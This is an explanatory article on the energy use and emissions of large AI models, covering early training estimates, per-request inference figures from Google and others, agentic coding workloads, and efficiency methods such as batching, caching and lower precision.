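# Green AI: the environmental cost of running large models, and whether company efficiency commitments reduce it

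## What is Green AI, and where does a deployed model use energy?

Green AI is research and practice that judges artificial intelligence systems by the resources they use, chiefly electricity, as well as by their accuracy or capability. The term dates from 2019, when the main concern was the resources needed to build research models. The focus has since shifted to large models in everyday use, such as the language models behind chat assistants and coding tools, which companies run around the clock in data centres with specialised chips. These companies have promised to make their models more efficient and their electricity cleaner. Whether those promises reduce the environmental impact depends largely on which impact is being considered.

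### Origins

In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (natural language processing), Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) gave an early and much-cited estimate of the energy needed to train a language model. They ran several well-known models for up to a day each, sampled the chips' power draw, and multiplied it by the full training times that developers had reported. Researchers in the field still use this basic calculation.

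BERT, a Google language model, drew about 12,000 watts for 79 hours on 64 graphics processors (GPUs). One watt sustained for one hour is a watt-hour (Wh). A thousand watt-hours make a kilowatt-hour (kWh), a million a megawatt-hour (MWh) and a trillion a terawatt-hour (TWh). BERT's hardware therefore used about 950 kWh. Data centres also use electricity for cooling and converting power. A data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE) is its total energy use divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. Strubell and colleagues multiplied the hardware's energy use by the 2018 world average PUE, 1.58, to get a total of about 1,500 kWh. The resulting emissions depend on the carbon intensity of electricity, which is the greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour generated, in grams of CO2 equivalent (a unit that converts methane and other gases into carbon dioxide). At the American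 average of the time, about 430 grams per kWh, BERT's emissions were about 650 kilograms, roughly one passenger's share of a flight across the United States.

The same paper's much larger, widely reported estimate was for neural architecture search, an automated search through many candidate designs. Strubell and colleagues put it at 284 tonnes, more than four times their figure for a car over its lifetime, including fuel. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) put the true figure at 3.2 tonnes, which made the earlier estimate about 88 times too high. Most of the 2022 paper's authors worked at Google, which had run the search. Strubell and colleagues had assumed that the search used older chips in an average data centre and tested full-size models, when it had used small stand-ins. Patterson and colleagues called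 the mistake understandable because the original developers had published no energy data.

Strubell and her colleagues also examined one of their own projects, using its logs rather than guesses about someone else's machines. Training the finished model once took 120 GPU-hours, while the whole project, including trials and failures, took about 240,000.

One month later Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, gave the concern its name. They wrote at the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, and set Green AI against "Red AI", research that in effect buys better results with massive computing power. The computation behind leading models had grown about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. They summed up the cost of a result R in a rough formula:

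Cost(R) ∝ E · D · H

Here E is the computation needed to process one example, D the size of the training data, and H the number of experiments a team runs to tune the model's settings. Doubling any of them doubles the total computation, while accuracy improves much more slowly. One image-recognition model, for example, used 35% more computation than its predecessor and was half a percentage point more accurate. Even so, in a sample of 60 papers from leading conferences, between 75% and 90% of those at each conference aimed for accuracy.

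Schwartz and colleagues asked researchers to treat efficiency as a criterion alongside accuracy. They wanted papers to report how many floating point operations (additions and multiplications) a result required, and to put a "price tag" on developing, training and running the model. Papers would also plot accuracy against computing budget, so that readers could see what a smaller budget would have achieved. They asked reviewers to credit gains in efficiency even when accuracy does not improve, and laboratories to release trained models so that others need not retrain them. They also wanted a student with a laptop to be able to write a first-rate paper. Their requests were addressed to researchers rather than companies selling a service, and they described Green AI as an option, not a mandate.

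"Green AI" recommended counting operations because the count is the same everywhere, whereas carbon emissions depend on the local grid and electricity use depends on the hardware. Patterson and colleagues replied that the count is a poor guide to energy, because fetching a number from main memory takes about 6,000 times as much energy as one 16-bit operation. At Google, machine learning made up 70% to 80% of all operations but only 10% to 15% of electricity use. This objection seems decisive for assessing environmental impact, and later studies mostly measure or estimate the energy itself.

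The definition has since broadened. A systematic review also titled *Green AI* (2025) found that most writers still start from Schwartz's wording, but that the term now covers a system's whole life cycle. *Towards Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds equity and governance to the definition.

### From training to inference

Training sets a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, by running it over a large body of data. Inference is the running of the trained model to answer requests. A developer trains a given model once, or at intervals, but spends energy on inference every time somebody uses it. An earlier paper by Patterson's group, *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), puts this into a simple formula:

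Footprint = (training energy + requests × energy per request) × carbon intensity

The energy used to train a model is fixed once training ends, but the energy used to answer requests keeps adding up for as long as people use the model. *How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 1,287 MWh for training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and works through a case of 700 million short requests a day at 0.42 Wh each. At that rate, the requests use as much electricity in under five days as training GPT-3 did. Because this compares an older model's training with a newer model's use, it gives only an order of magnitude.

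Researchers were slow to study the energy that deployed models use for inference. A single training run is easy to measure because it has a beginning and an end. Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell (2023) believed that *Power Hungry Processing* was the first study devoted solely to inference. By then, chat assistants had made inference central to the debate.

Estimates of inference's share range from about 30% to 90%, and much of the spread comes from differences in what people count. *Sustainable AI* (Wu, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2022) gives several figures for Meta. Inference took 70% of the power capacity of Meta's AI infrastructure. It accounted for 65% of the operational carbon of a translation model, but only about half for recommendation models, which Meta retrains constantly on fresh data. For one of these recommendation models, 31% of the energy went to storing and preparing data,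 29% to experiments and training, and 40% to inference. Excluding the data work raises inference's share from 40% to 58%. Luccioni and colleagues put inference at about one-third of Meta's end-to-end machine learning carbon footprint.

Recent work often cites a figure of 90% for inference; Jegham and colleagues, for instance, write that it may take "up to 90%" of a model's lifetime energy. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* had earlier quoted an estimate of 80–90% from the chipmaker NVIDIA, citing a 2019 source, and Luccioni and colleagues report the same range from Amazon's cloud business. Both estimates describe computing work, not metered electricity. Later citations also do not always match the original sources. Johnson (2026), in *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference*, credits Wu and colleagues with "over 90%" on one page and about one-third on another.

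Google's figure rests on better evidence. Patterson and colleagues measured the energy used by all machine learning at the company, including research, during one week of April in 2019, 2020 and 2021. Inference took about 60% of the energy and training about 40%. Those measurements predate ChatGPT, and newer sources contradict one another. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) attributes the vast majority of AI's energy use to inference, while *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), from the same month, says inference accounts for a minority but will eventually rival or overtake training. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) says training occupied nearly 70% of AI data centre capacity until recently. For video generation, *Measured from the feed* (2026) puts training at about a third of the 2026 footprint, but its training estimate is extrapolated from a few runs of small open-source models. A fair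 guess is that inference takes more than half of the energy of a widely used product, but less than half at a company that is training its next large model.

Whether a change saves energy overall can depend on how energy use is split between training and inference. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* describes a hypothetical model that uses twice as much energy to train but 20% less to run. If training originally used 10 of every 100 units of energy and inference used 90, the change would lower the total to 92. If training used 60 and inference used 40, it would raise the total to 152.

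### One request, step by step

When someone types a question into a chat assistant, the network carries it to a data centre, where software assigns it to a machine. The machine has a host computer, with ordinary processors and memory, and accelerators, which are GPUs or similar chips built for the arithmetic that models use. Smaller models may first classify the question and select the large model that will answer it. If the assistant looks things up before it replies, other machines search a database.

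The model then works in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes the prompt as tokens, units of about three-quarters of an English word. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the accelerators can process them together in large matrix multiplications. This keeps the chips' arithmetic units fully busy and their power draw high. The machine stores the intermediate results to avoid recomputing them.

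Decode, the second phase, produces the answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so the work within a single answer cannot run in parallel as it does in the first phase. For every token, the chips must fetch the model's parameters and the stored results from memory again, and memory access uses a lot of energy, as Patterson and colleagues pointed out. Operators reduce the energy used per answer by processing many users' requests in one batch.

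Johnson hypothesizes that a token of output takes three to five times as much energy as a token of input. Measurements give the general point some support. Luccioni and colleagues tested 88 models and found that writing ten new tokens took on average 15 times as much energy as filling in one missing word. The two tasks used different models, so length cannot be the whole explanation. Still, a short question that calls for a long answer can easily use more energy than a long document that calls for a one-word verdict. An agentic task, in which a model makes many calls in sequence after one human instruction, repeats both the input and output phases with each call.

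Other equipment draws power alongside the accelerators. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, metered the machines behind Google's Gemini assistant and found that the median text request used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. Accelerators took 58% of this energy, and the host's processors and memory took 25%. Another 10% went to idle machines, which Google keeps on to prevent delays during traffic surges or breakdowns. Cooling, power conversion and other overheads took the remaining 8% (the shares are rounded). The service therefore used 1.72 Wh in total for every watt-hour used by the accelerators, so a study that meters only the chips will miss much of the energy use. These figures cover only Google's own data centres, which are unusually efficient, with a reported average PUE of 1.09. They exclude the user's device, the external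 network and the training of the model.

Emissions also come from sources other than electricity. Companies sort their greenhouse gas emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers what a company emits directly, such as the exhaust from a diesel backup generator at its data centre. Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the energy it buys, such as those from a gas power station that supplies the data centre. Scope 3 covers emissions from its suppliers and customers, such as the factory that makes its accelerators. Emissions from making chips, servers and buildings are called embodied emissions, and they are hard to estimate. Wu and colleagues had so little data on AI servers that they used an Apple desktop computer as a stand-in. They estimated from this that embodied emissions make up roughly 30% of the footprint of Meta's large machine learning tasks, if electricity is counted at the average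 mix of the local grid.

### Three measures that can move apart

A claim that AI is becoming greener may be about the energy each task takes, about the total energy a company or an industry uses, or about the emissions a company reports. Good news about one is not necessarily good news about the others. An invented company makes the point:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests served | 1 billion | 5 billion | five times as many |
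| Energy per request | 1 Wh | 0.4 Wh | down 60% |
| Total energy | 1,000 MWh | 2,000 MWh | up 100% |
| Carbon intensity of its electricity | 400 g/kWh | 300 g/kWh | down 25% |
| Reported emissions from electricity | 400 tonnes | 600 tonnes | up 50% |

The company uses twice as much electricity as before and emits 50% more carbon, even though it can truthfully announce that it has cut the energy per request by more than half and moved to cleaner power. If some of the new traffic had come because requests were cheaper, economists would call this a rebound effect. Wu and colleagues saw something like this at Meta, where two years of optimisation cut the power needed for AI by 28.5% compared with what it would otherwise have been, but total demand still rose.

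Reported emissions can also diverge from total energy use, because accounting rules let a firm calculate its emissions from the clean power it has contracted for instead of its grid's average mix. If the invented company bought enough such contracts in its second year, it could report no emissions from electricity while its machines still used 2,000 MWh. Schwartz and colleagues raised a similar doubt in 2019, writing that buying carbon credits might not be as effective as using less energy.

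## How much energy does one request use?

A server behind a chat assistant handles many people's requests at once, so each request accounts for only part of the electricity the server draws. A rough formula for that part is:

Energy per request = (server power × time ÷ requests served at once + share of idle capacity) × PUE

The time is how long the server spends on the request. The share of idle capacity is the request's portion of the energy that spare machines use while idle. PUE accounts for cooling and other overheads.

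Some invented numbers show how the formula works. If a server draws 8 kilowatts and handles 200 requests at once, writing 40 tokens a second for each, it writes 8,000 tokens a second. A watt is one joule per second, so each token takes one joule. A 500-token answer takes 12.5 seconds and uses 500 joules, which is 0.14 Wh, or 0.15 Wh at a PUE of 1.1. If only 20 people are using the server and it still draws 8 kilowatts, it writes 800 tokens a second. The same answer still takes 12.5 seconds but uses ten times as much energy, about 1.5 Wh. These figures leave out idle machines and the energy used to read the prompt.

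A real server draws somewhat less power when it is less busy, so the gap would be smaller than tenfold. It would still be large, because fetching the model's parameters from memory takes the same energy whether the server is adding a token to 20 answers or to 200. Outsiders cannot see the batch size. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (Bistline and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the carbon accounting company Watershed, lists it among the figures that AI companies have commercial reasons to keep secret.

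### Google's measurement

Google has these figures for its own service. For their August 2025 study of the Gemini assistant, Elsworth and colleagues listed every model behind the app, including the small ones that classify, rank and route prompts, and identified the machines that ran them. They metered electricity at the machines' power supplies, including idle time, multiplied it by each campus's PUE and divided the total by the number of prompts. The median prompt used 0.24 Wh, which a 100-watt television uses in just under nine seconds. The AI chips accounted for 0.14 Wh of that.

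A narrower method gave only 0.10 Wh. In the company's summary of the study, *How much energy does Google's AI use?*, Vahdat and Dean (2025) attribute this to counting only the active chips, as many other studies do. That is part of the reason, but the technical paper shows that the narrow calculation also used only the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres, to imitate a well-run benchmark. Leaving out host computers, idle machines and cooling lowers the estimate by 0.10 Wh, and choosing the best sites lowers it by another 0.04 Wh.

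Even the wider method omits training, data storage, the user's device and the external network. In *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, David Mytton, who writes about sustainable computing, welcomed the study but listed further gaps. The study covers only text, not images or video, and excludes Google's other AI products, such as the AI summaries in its search engine. It doesn't define "prompt" precisely, and it gives no energy per token and no percentiles other than the median. Vahdat and Dean say in their footnotes that no independent party has verified the data.

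The 0.24 Wh figure is an unusual kind of median. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models rather than individual prompts by energy use, and counted through the prompts to the halfway point. The figure is the average for the model that served the middle prompt. They chose a median because a few prompts, either very long or sent to little-used models, use a disproportionate share of the energy and would make the mean unrepresentative of a typical user.

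The median is a sensible way to describe a typical user, but it can't be used to calculate total energy use. For example, if 60 of 100 prompts go to a small model at 0.2 Wh each, 30 to a medium one at 1 Wh and 10 to a large one at 10 Wh, the median is 0.2 Wh. Multiplying that by 100 gives 20 Wh, but the actual total is 142 Wh. If the large model's consumption doubled, the total would rise to 242 Wh and the median would not change. Google has not published the mean for Gemini, so the size of this gap is unknown.

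### Other figures for a chat request

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a June 2025 blog post that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh. He gave no method, so, as Elsworth and colleagues point out, it is impossible to know which parts of the service the number includes. His figure is also an average, which is not directly comparable with Google's median.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that a typical query to GPT-4o, then the main ChatGPT model, used about 0.3 Wh. Its analyst Josh You based the figure on the amount of arithmetic involved, assuming a model with about 100 billion active parameters, NVIDIA's H100 chips and an answer of 500 tokens. These assumptions are guesses about a closed model, but they are published, so others can replace them with better ones.

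A group at Microsoft came at the problem by simulation. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, used a formula much like the one above, with the server's total output in tokens per second in place of time and batch size:

Energy per request = PUE × server power × output tokens ÷ tokens per second

They took the speeds from benchmarks of open models on fully loaded servers. A server with eight H100 chips can draw up to 10.2 kilowatts, and they assumed it would typically run at about 70% of that. They then drew 10,000 random combinations of answer length, server power and PUE, with 500 input tokens and a median of 300 output tokens. For three open models with more than 200 billion parameters, the median was 0.31 Wh per query, and the middle half of the results ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 Wh. Much of that range reflects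 differences in answer length, so it is not a margin of error for any particular product's figure.

The four numbers are closer together than their methods justify. For instance, Google's includes idle machines, while Microsoft's does not. When Oviedo and colleagues scaled up to a whole data centre, they added 31% for spare capacity, uneven demand and networking, which would raise 0.31 Wh to about 0.41. Google, OpenAI and Microsoft also have an interest in a low number. Measurements of open models are better evidence because anyone can repeat them. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, the simulation gave a median of 0.39 Wh, while two separate groups had measured the equivalent of 0.21 Wh. Most such measurements cover only the GPUs. A few tenths of a watt-hour therefore seems right for a short text answer from a 2024 or 2025 chat model on a busy server.

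The Microsoft simulation also shows that multiplying the median energy per query by the number of queries can greatly underestimate the total. At the median of 0.31 Wh each, a billion queries would use 0.31 gigawatt-hours (a gigawatt-hour is a thousand MWh). Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a billion ordinary queries a day use 0.7 gigawatt-hours. Part of the difference is the extra 31%, and the rest comes from the minority of queries with long answers.

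### Why some outside estimates were 4 to 20 times higher

For years the best-known number was about 3 Wh per ChatGPT query, which the researcher Alex de Vries calculated in 2023. The International Energy Agency (IEA) later published estimates above 1 Wh for two open models. AI Energy Score, a public benchmark, measured a third at 1.7 Wh, or about 1 Wh after Oviedo and colleagues adjusted for the more compact number format that large services use. They set these figures against their own:

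| Source | Model | Outside figure (Wh) | Microsoft simulation (Wh) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Vries | ChatGPT | 2.9 | 0.31 | 9 |
| AI Energy Score | Llama 3.1 70B | 1.01 | 0.09 | 11 |
| IEA | Mixtral 8x22B | 1.25 | 0.06 | 21 |
| IEA | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.25 | 0.63 | 4 |

The outside figures all assume a server that handles one request at a time, without the software that large services use to keep their chips busy. The formula therefore sets the number of requests served at once to 1 and assigns all of the server's energy use to that request. Measurements can have the same flaw. When Luccioni and other colleagues metered an open model called BLOOM for 18 days without batching requests, it averaged 4 Wh per prompt.

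AI Energy Score uses a batch of one to compare models on equal terms. Multiplying its results by the traffic of a commercial service overstates the service's energy use, because commercial services batch requests together, which lowers the energy used per request. The benchmark also leaves out cooling and other facility overheads, which lowers its results. According to Bistline and colleagues, including these overheads would raise the results by 25% to 100%, far less than batching lowers them.

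The higher figures can be right for some services. The Microsoft simulation assumes full servers, but many servers run below capacity. Google's data include models with so little traffic that their prompts use far more energy than prompts to other models. A company that rents eight GPUs for an internal chatbot and leaves them idle most of the day may well use several watt-hours per answer.

### Long answers and agents

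The figures so far are for short questions and short replies, but reasoning models generate long working notes before they answer, and these also count as output tokens. When Oviedo and colleagues raised the median output from 300 tokens to 5,000, the median energy rose 13-fold, to 3.91 Wh, and many queries used more than 10 Wh. In the *Joule* version of their paper, they attribute the increase partly to the extra tokens and partly to servers handling fewer long requests at once. They probably underestimate the energy used by very long answers, because they assume that a server's speed stops falling beyond 4,000 tokens. They calculate that if one query in ten were long, a service with a billion queries a day would use 1.7 gigawatt-hours daily instead of 0.7.

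Bistline and colleagues estimate that agentic tasks take from 5 to more than 50 model calls per instruction. The fullest record of one person's agentic use is in *The real energy use of agentic AI* (Skeptical Science, August 2026), by the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather. Hausfather works at the payments company Stripe and relies heavily on Claude Code, a program in which Anthropic's models write code, run it, read the results and try again. The program logs every call and its token count on the user's own computer.

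Hausfather typed 1,138 prompts in eight weeks. They led to more than 14,000 model calls, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. Hausfather's best estimate of the electricity used is about 170 kWh, with a range of 70 to 330 kWh. That is about 150 Wh per prompt, some 600 times Google's median. The calls were large, averaging some 230,000 tokens each, the length of a long novel. The number of calls explains little of the difference from Google's median, since each prompt led to 12 calls on average and 12 ordinary chat prompts would use about 3 Wh.

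Nearly all of those tokens were text that the model had already processed. A language model has no memory of its own between calls, so the program resends the entire history each time, including the instructions, the files it has opened and the results of every earlier step. Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions, roughly what Claude Code used in early 2026, and adds 2,000 at each step. After 50 calls it has sent 3.45 million tokens, of which only about 118,000 were new. Doubling the number of steps would more than triple the number of tokens resent.

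The server avoids repeating the work by saving intermediate results from earlier calls in a cache and retrieving them when the same text comes back. Retrieval takes some energy, but much less than computing the results again. Nobody outside the AI companies knows the exact saving. Hausfather assumed that a cached token takes 10% of the energy of a fresh one, because Anthropic charges 10% as much for it, and tried 1% and 25% as limits.

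For the other tokens, Hausfather's main calculation used the default factors in Bistline and colleagues' paper, 0.32 Wh per 1,000 tokens of input and 0.96 Wh per 1,000 tokens of output. The rounded shares in the article are enough to reconstruct the result:

| Kind of token | Millions of tokens | Wh per 1,000 tokens | Energy (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reread from the cache (96%) | 3,072 | 0.032 | 98 |
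| New input (3.6%) | 115 | 0.32 | 37 |
| Output (0.4%) | 13 | 0.96 | 12 |
| All tokens | 3,200 | | 147 |
| All tokens, at a PUE of 1.1 | | | 162 |

If cached tokens took 1% of the energy of fresh ones, the total would be about 65 kWh. At 25%, it would be about 325 kWh. These are almost exactly the limits of the published range, so the range mostly reflects uncertainty about how much energy cached tokens use and leaves out several other sources of uncertainty.

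One of them concerns the factors, which Bistline and colleagues derived from Google's 0.24 Wh by assuming that the median Gemini prompt involves about 500 tokens and that an output token takes three times as much energy as an input token. Google has never published the number of tokens. If it were 1,000, both factors and Hausfather's total would halve. Google's figure also already includes cooling, so multiplying by PUE seems to count it twice, an error of less than 10%. Finally, Hausfather applied these factors, which describe Gemini in May 2025, to Claude in the summer of 2026.

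Longer requests also use more energy. Bistline and colleagues warn that constant energy factors will tend to underestimate the energy used by long contexts and agents, because the energy for reading a prompt grows faster than its length and each output token takes more energy as the context grows. Epoch AI estimates that, without a cache, GPT-4o uses 0.3 Wh for a short question, 2.5 Wh with about 10,000 tokens of input and 40 Wh with about 100,000.

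### Comparing estimates for agents

Seven months before Hausfather, the software developer Simon Couch did a similar analysis of Claude Code logs and got much smaller numbers. *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) put the median session at 41 Wh, compared with about 600 Wh for Hausfather's. Couch's median session had 24 calls and about 592,000 tokens. Five of those calls came from messages Couch typed, so each message used roughly 8 Wh.

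Most of this gap comes from the two men's habits. Hausfather's median session processed about ten million tokens, including those used by "subagents", to which the main agent assigns parts of a large data analysis. Per million tokens, Couch's session used about 70 Wh and Hausfather's about 60. Couch's sessions are lighter, but he often runs two or three agents at once, and the estimate for his median working day is 1,300 Wh. Hausfather averaged 3,000 Wh a day, more than two refrigerators use, and his heaviest day reached 11,000 Wh.

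The close match per token is weaker evidence than it looks. Couch started from Epoch AI's 40 Wh for a very long prompt to GPT-4o and needed to divide it between input and output. Anthropic charged five times as much for output, so Couch assumed that output also took five times as much energy:

40 Wh ÷ (0.1 + 5 × 0.00053) million tokens ≈ 390 Wh per million input tokens

This gives about 1,950 Wh per million output tokens. Cached tokens cost a tenth as much as input tokens, which gives 39 Wh per million. Couch calls the use of prices "pretty silly", since prices also reflect business strategy. Hausfather took the same 10% from the same price list, and cached tokens dominate both logs, so the two estimates were likely to agree even if the 10% is wrong.

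Couch had one check that does not depend on the cache. At about 17.50 dollars and 1,300 Wh a day, the agents used about 75 Wh per dollar of list price. Multiplying this by Anthropic's annual revenue at the time, around 10 billion dollars, implies an average of about 85 megawatts for all its inference. A separate estimate by You, at Epoch AI, had been more than 80 megawatts. Both figures are rough, and many users pay a flat subscription instead of list prices, but the comparison would probably have revealed a tenfold error.

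Direct measurements of agents are rarer. The documentation for Boettiger's energy monitor cites a 2025 study in which two experimental agent methods, Reflexion and LATS, increased the energy used per task by a factor of 62 to 137. Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, estimated in September 2026 that a typical agentic session uses 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session with the same model, and that a heavy agentic session uses more than 100 times as much.

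The multiples of 27 and 600 can both be right because they come from different comparisons. Sustainable AI Group compares whole sessions on the same model. Hausfather compares a single typed instruction, from an unusually heavy user of a large model, with one prompt to Gemini, which may go to a much smaller model. For an ordinary office worker who occasionally gives an agent a task, a few watt-hours to a few tens of watt-hours per task is a more plausible guess than 150, though no representative survey of users exists to confirm it.

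### Estimating closed models from open ones

Anyone with the right hardware can run an open model, whose parameters the developer has released, and measure the energy it uses. But the most widely used models are closed, and users can only send them text and receive text back. Researchers therefore have to infer a closed model's energy use from what they can observe, mainly its speed.

Jegham and colleagues estimated energy use per request in 2025 from public benchmarks that record how long each model takes to begin an answer and how many tokens it writes per second. They multiplied the total time by the power of the server they believed the model ran on, and divided by an assumed batch of eight requests. They classed flagship models of unknown size as "large" and assigned them eight GPUs, which made each request responsible for about 6% of the server's rated power. Their estimate for a short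 GPT-4o request, 0.42 Wh, falls within the range of the Microsoft simulation. For a long request, with 10,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens, they estimated that the most demanding models used more than 29 Wh.

The assumed batch size is the weakest point of this method. Estimated energy is inversely proportional to batch size, so if the true size were 64, every estimate would fall to an eighth. Jegham and colleagues defend their choice by noting that most models start to answer within a second, as models did in earlier studies with batches of 4 to 16. Newer chips and software may allow larger batches at the same speed.

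A slower response can even use less energy. When a provider puts more requests into each batch, every answer takes a little longer but uses less energy, while the formula gives a higher estimate because of the longer wait. Jegham and colleagues also found that GPT-4o mini, a small model, ran more slowly through OpenAI's own service than through Microsoft's, and inferred that OpenAI was running it on older chips. That may be right, but larger batches might also explain the difference.

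Google's figure allows a rare check on Jegham's method. Bistline and colleagues report that the method gives 1.6 to 2.2 Wh for a medium-length Gemini prompt, seven to nine times Google's median. The comparison is imperfect because "medium" here means 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and Google's median prompt may be much shorter. The longer output could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

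Sustainable AI Group designed its newer method, CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range), to rely less on such guesses. Its researchers ran more than 20 open models, with 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, in over 2,400 tests that varied the chips, the batch size and how each model was divided among chips. They then matched each closed model to the open models with the most similar performance and estimated its energy use from the measured power curves. The method therefore uses a range of measured conditions instead of a single fixed batch.

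The match can still be wrong, because one model may be fast because it is small and another equally fast because its owner has better chips or software. The tests may also not include an open model built like the closed one. Sustainable AI Group calibrates its estimates against the few figures that companies have published, so agreement with those figures is not an independent test of the estimates. Gemini runs on Google's own chips, called TPUs, and no accessible tool can measure their energy use. For Gemini, the method therefore starts from Google's published energy figure for its chips, which dates from May 2025, and projects it forward to models that Google released later.

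The results also depend on the settings. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* uses a default PUE of 1.45, an American average, which makes every result a third higher than it would be at Google's 1.09. The dashboard also gives every model the same number of tokens to process. This is fair for comparing energy per token, but some models write far more than others to finish the same job, so a model that looks efficient on the dashboard could use more energy on a real task.

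Despite those reservations, the results are useful for comparing models. The same workload can use more than 30 times as much energy on one model as on another. On average, the developers' most capable tiers use nearly four times as much as their lightweight ones. In about one in five comparisons, the cheaper model was estimated to use more energy, which is another reason to distrust estimates based on prices. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between a model's release date and its energy use.

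The companies could settle most of these questions by publishing their own measurements, but they have published very little so far. In August 2026 Bistline and colleagues described Google as the only developer of leading models with detailed figures per prompt. OpenAI had given only Altman's number, and Hausfather could find nothing from Anthropic. The French developer Mistral had published carbon and water figures for a 400-token reply in July 2025. At the end of September, Heatmap reported in *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) that no company had disclosed how its models compare with one another in energy use. A month later, Adolf still relied on the same three 2025 figures of 0.34, 0.24 and 0.3 Wh in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (2026).

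No laboratory appears to have released a figure per request or per token since then. Google's measurement is more than 18 months old. The company says the energy used by its median prompt had fallen 33-fold in the year before that measurement, so the current figure could be very different.

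## How do companies make a deployed model use less energy?

When a language model writes an answer, its chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *Only Accepted Tokens Count*, cite figures for recent NVIDIA chips which imply that fetching a 16-bit number from memory takes about 370 times as much energy as an arithmetic operation on it. Patterson and colleagues gave a much higher ratio. An H100 can perform about 316 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, but a model writing for a single user needs only about 10 per byte, so most of the arithmetic units sit idle while the chip still draws power. Many of the methods below save energy by producing more text each time the chip reads from memory, or by reducing the amount of data it reads.

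### Sharing work between requests

Batching saves energy by letting many requests share each fetch of the parameters. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, on one H100, going from one request at a time to 64 cut the energy per output token by a factor of 43 to 47. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 46 models in 1,858 configurations and found a three- to fivefold gain from larger batches. The higher figure starts from the worst case, a chip serving one person, and the savings shrink as batches grow. Qwen 3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, used 0.209 joules per token with 128 conversations in a batch and 0.151 with 512, so quadrupling the batch size saved only 28%.

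Larger batches slow each answer. Ma and colleagues found that the wait between tokens on conventional models was 9% to 34% longer at a batch of 32 than at a batch of one. Memory also limits the batch, because the server must store every user's context. Chung and colleagues could run 512 conversations at once on Qwen 3 32B, but only 128 science problems, for which the model wrote long working notes. A conversational reply used 95 joules (0.03 Wh), and a worked solution used 2,192 joules (0.6 Wh).

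Long prompts also reduce the energy savings from batching. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared batches of 16 requests with single requests for ten-token answers. Batching cut the energy per token by a factor of 6.31 with a 512-token prompt but only 1.17 with a 4,000-token prompt, probably because reading a long prompt already keeps the chip busy.

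Caching lets the server avoid repeating prefill for the history that coding agents resend at every step. *When Fancy Eviction Fails* (2026) explains that the new prompt must match the stored one exactly from the first token, so one changed word near the beginning makes the rest of the cache unusable. Caching doesn't reduce the quality of the answer, which arrives sooner. In an example from *Cache Your Prompt When It's Green* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter model took 1.7 seconds on average to begin a reply, while loading the stored context took 0.03 seconds. Caching does require extra memory and storage.

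Estimates of how much energy caching saves vary with the share of the work spent processing the input (prefill). *PrefixBench-H100* (2026) measured savings of about 20% to 31% per request when requests shared their first 8,192 tokens. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) estimated a 46% saving for a recorded software agent session in which 95% of the tokens came from the cache. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues, 2026) modelled the median request to GitHub Copilot's coding agent, which has 68,000 input tokens, 63,000 of them cached. It estimated that caching cuts the energy a small model uses for this request by 63%, from 1,788 joules to 669.

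Most of the 669 joules is spent reading the stored results for all 68,000 tokens, which the model must do for every new token it writes, even with caching. From these figures, a cached token takes about 32% as much energy as a fresh one, more than the 25% upper limit Hausfather used when estimating his own agentic use. The percentage should be smaller for larger models, because the energy for processing fresh input rises faster with model size than the energy for reading the cache. The 32% figure is also an extrapolation, since the formula was fitted to much shorter requests.

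### Smaller numbers and smaller models

Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the number of bytes the chip has to fetch. But converting between formats takes work, which may use more energy than it saves when batches are small. Chung and colleagues compared 8-bit and 16-bit versions of the same models. With 8 to 16 requests in a batch, the 8-bit version used more energy in all seven comparisons, by a median of 30%. With 65 to 256 requests, it used less in 11 of 12, by a median of 11%. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) found a larger saving, about 30%, on Meta's Llama 3 405B.

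Lower precision can make answers worse. *RequestRouter* (2026) tested one model on five benchmarks of 300 questions each. The 8-bit version scored at most 1.3 percentage points below the 16-bit version, a difference that could be due to chance. A 4-bit version lost up to 3.67 points.

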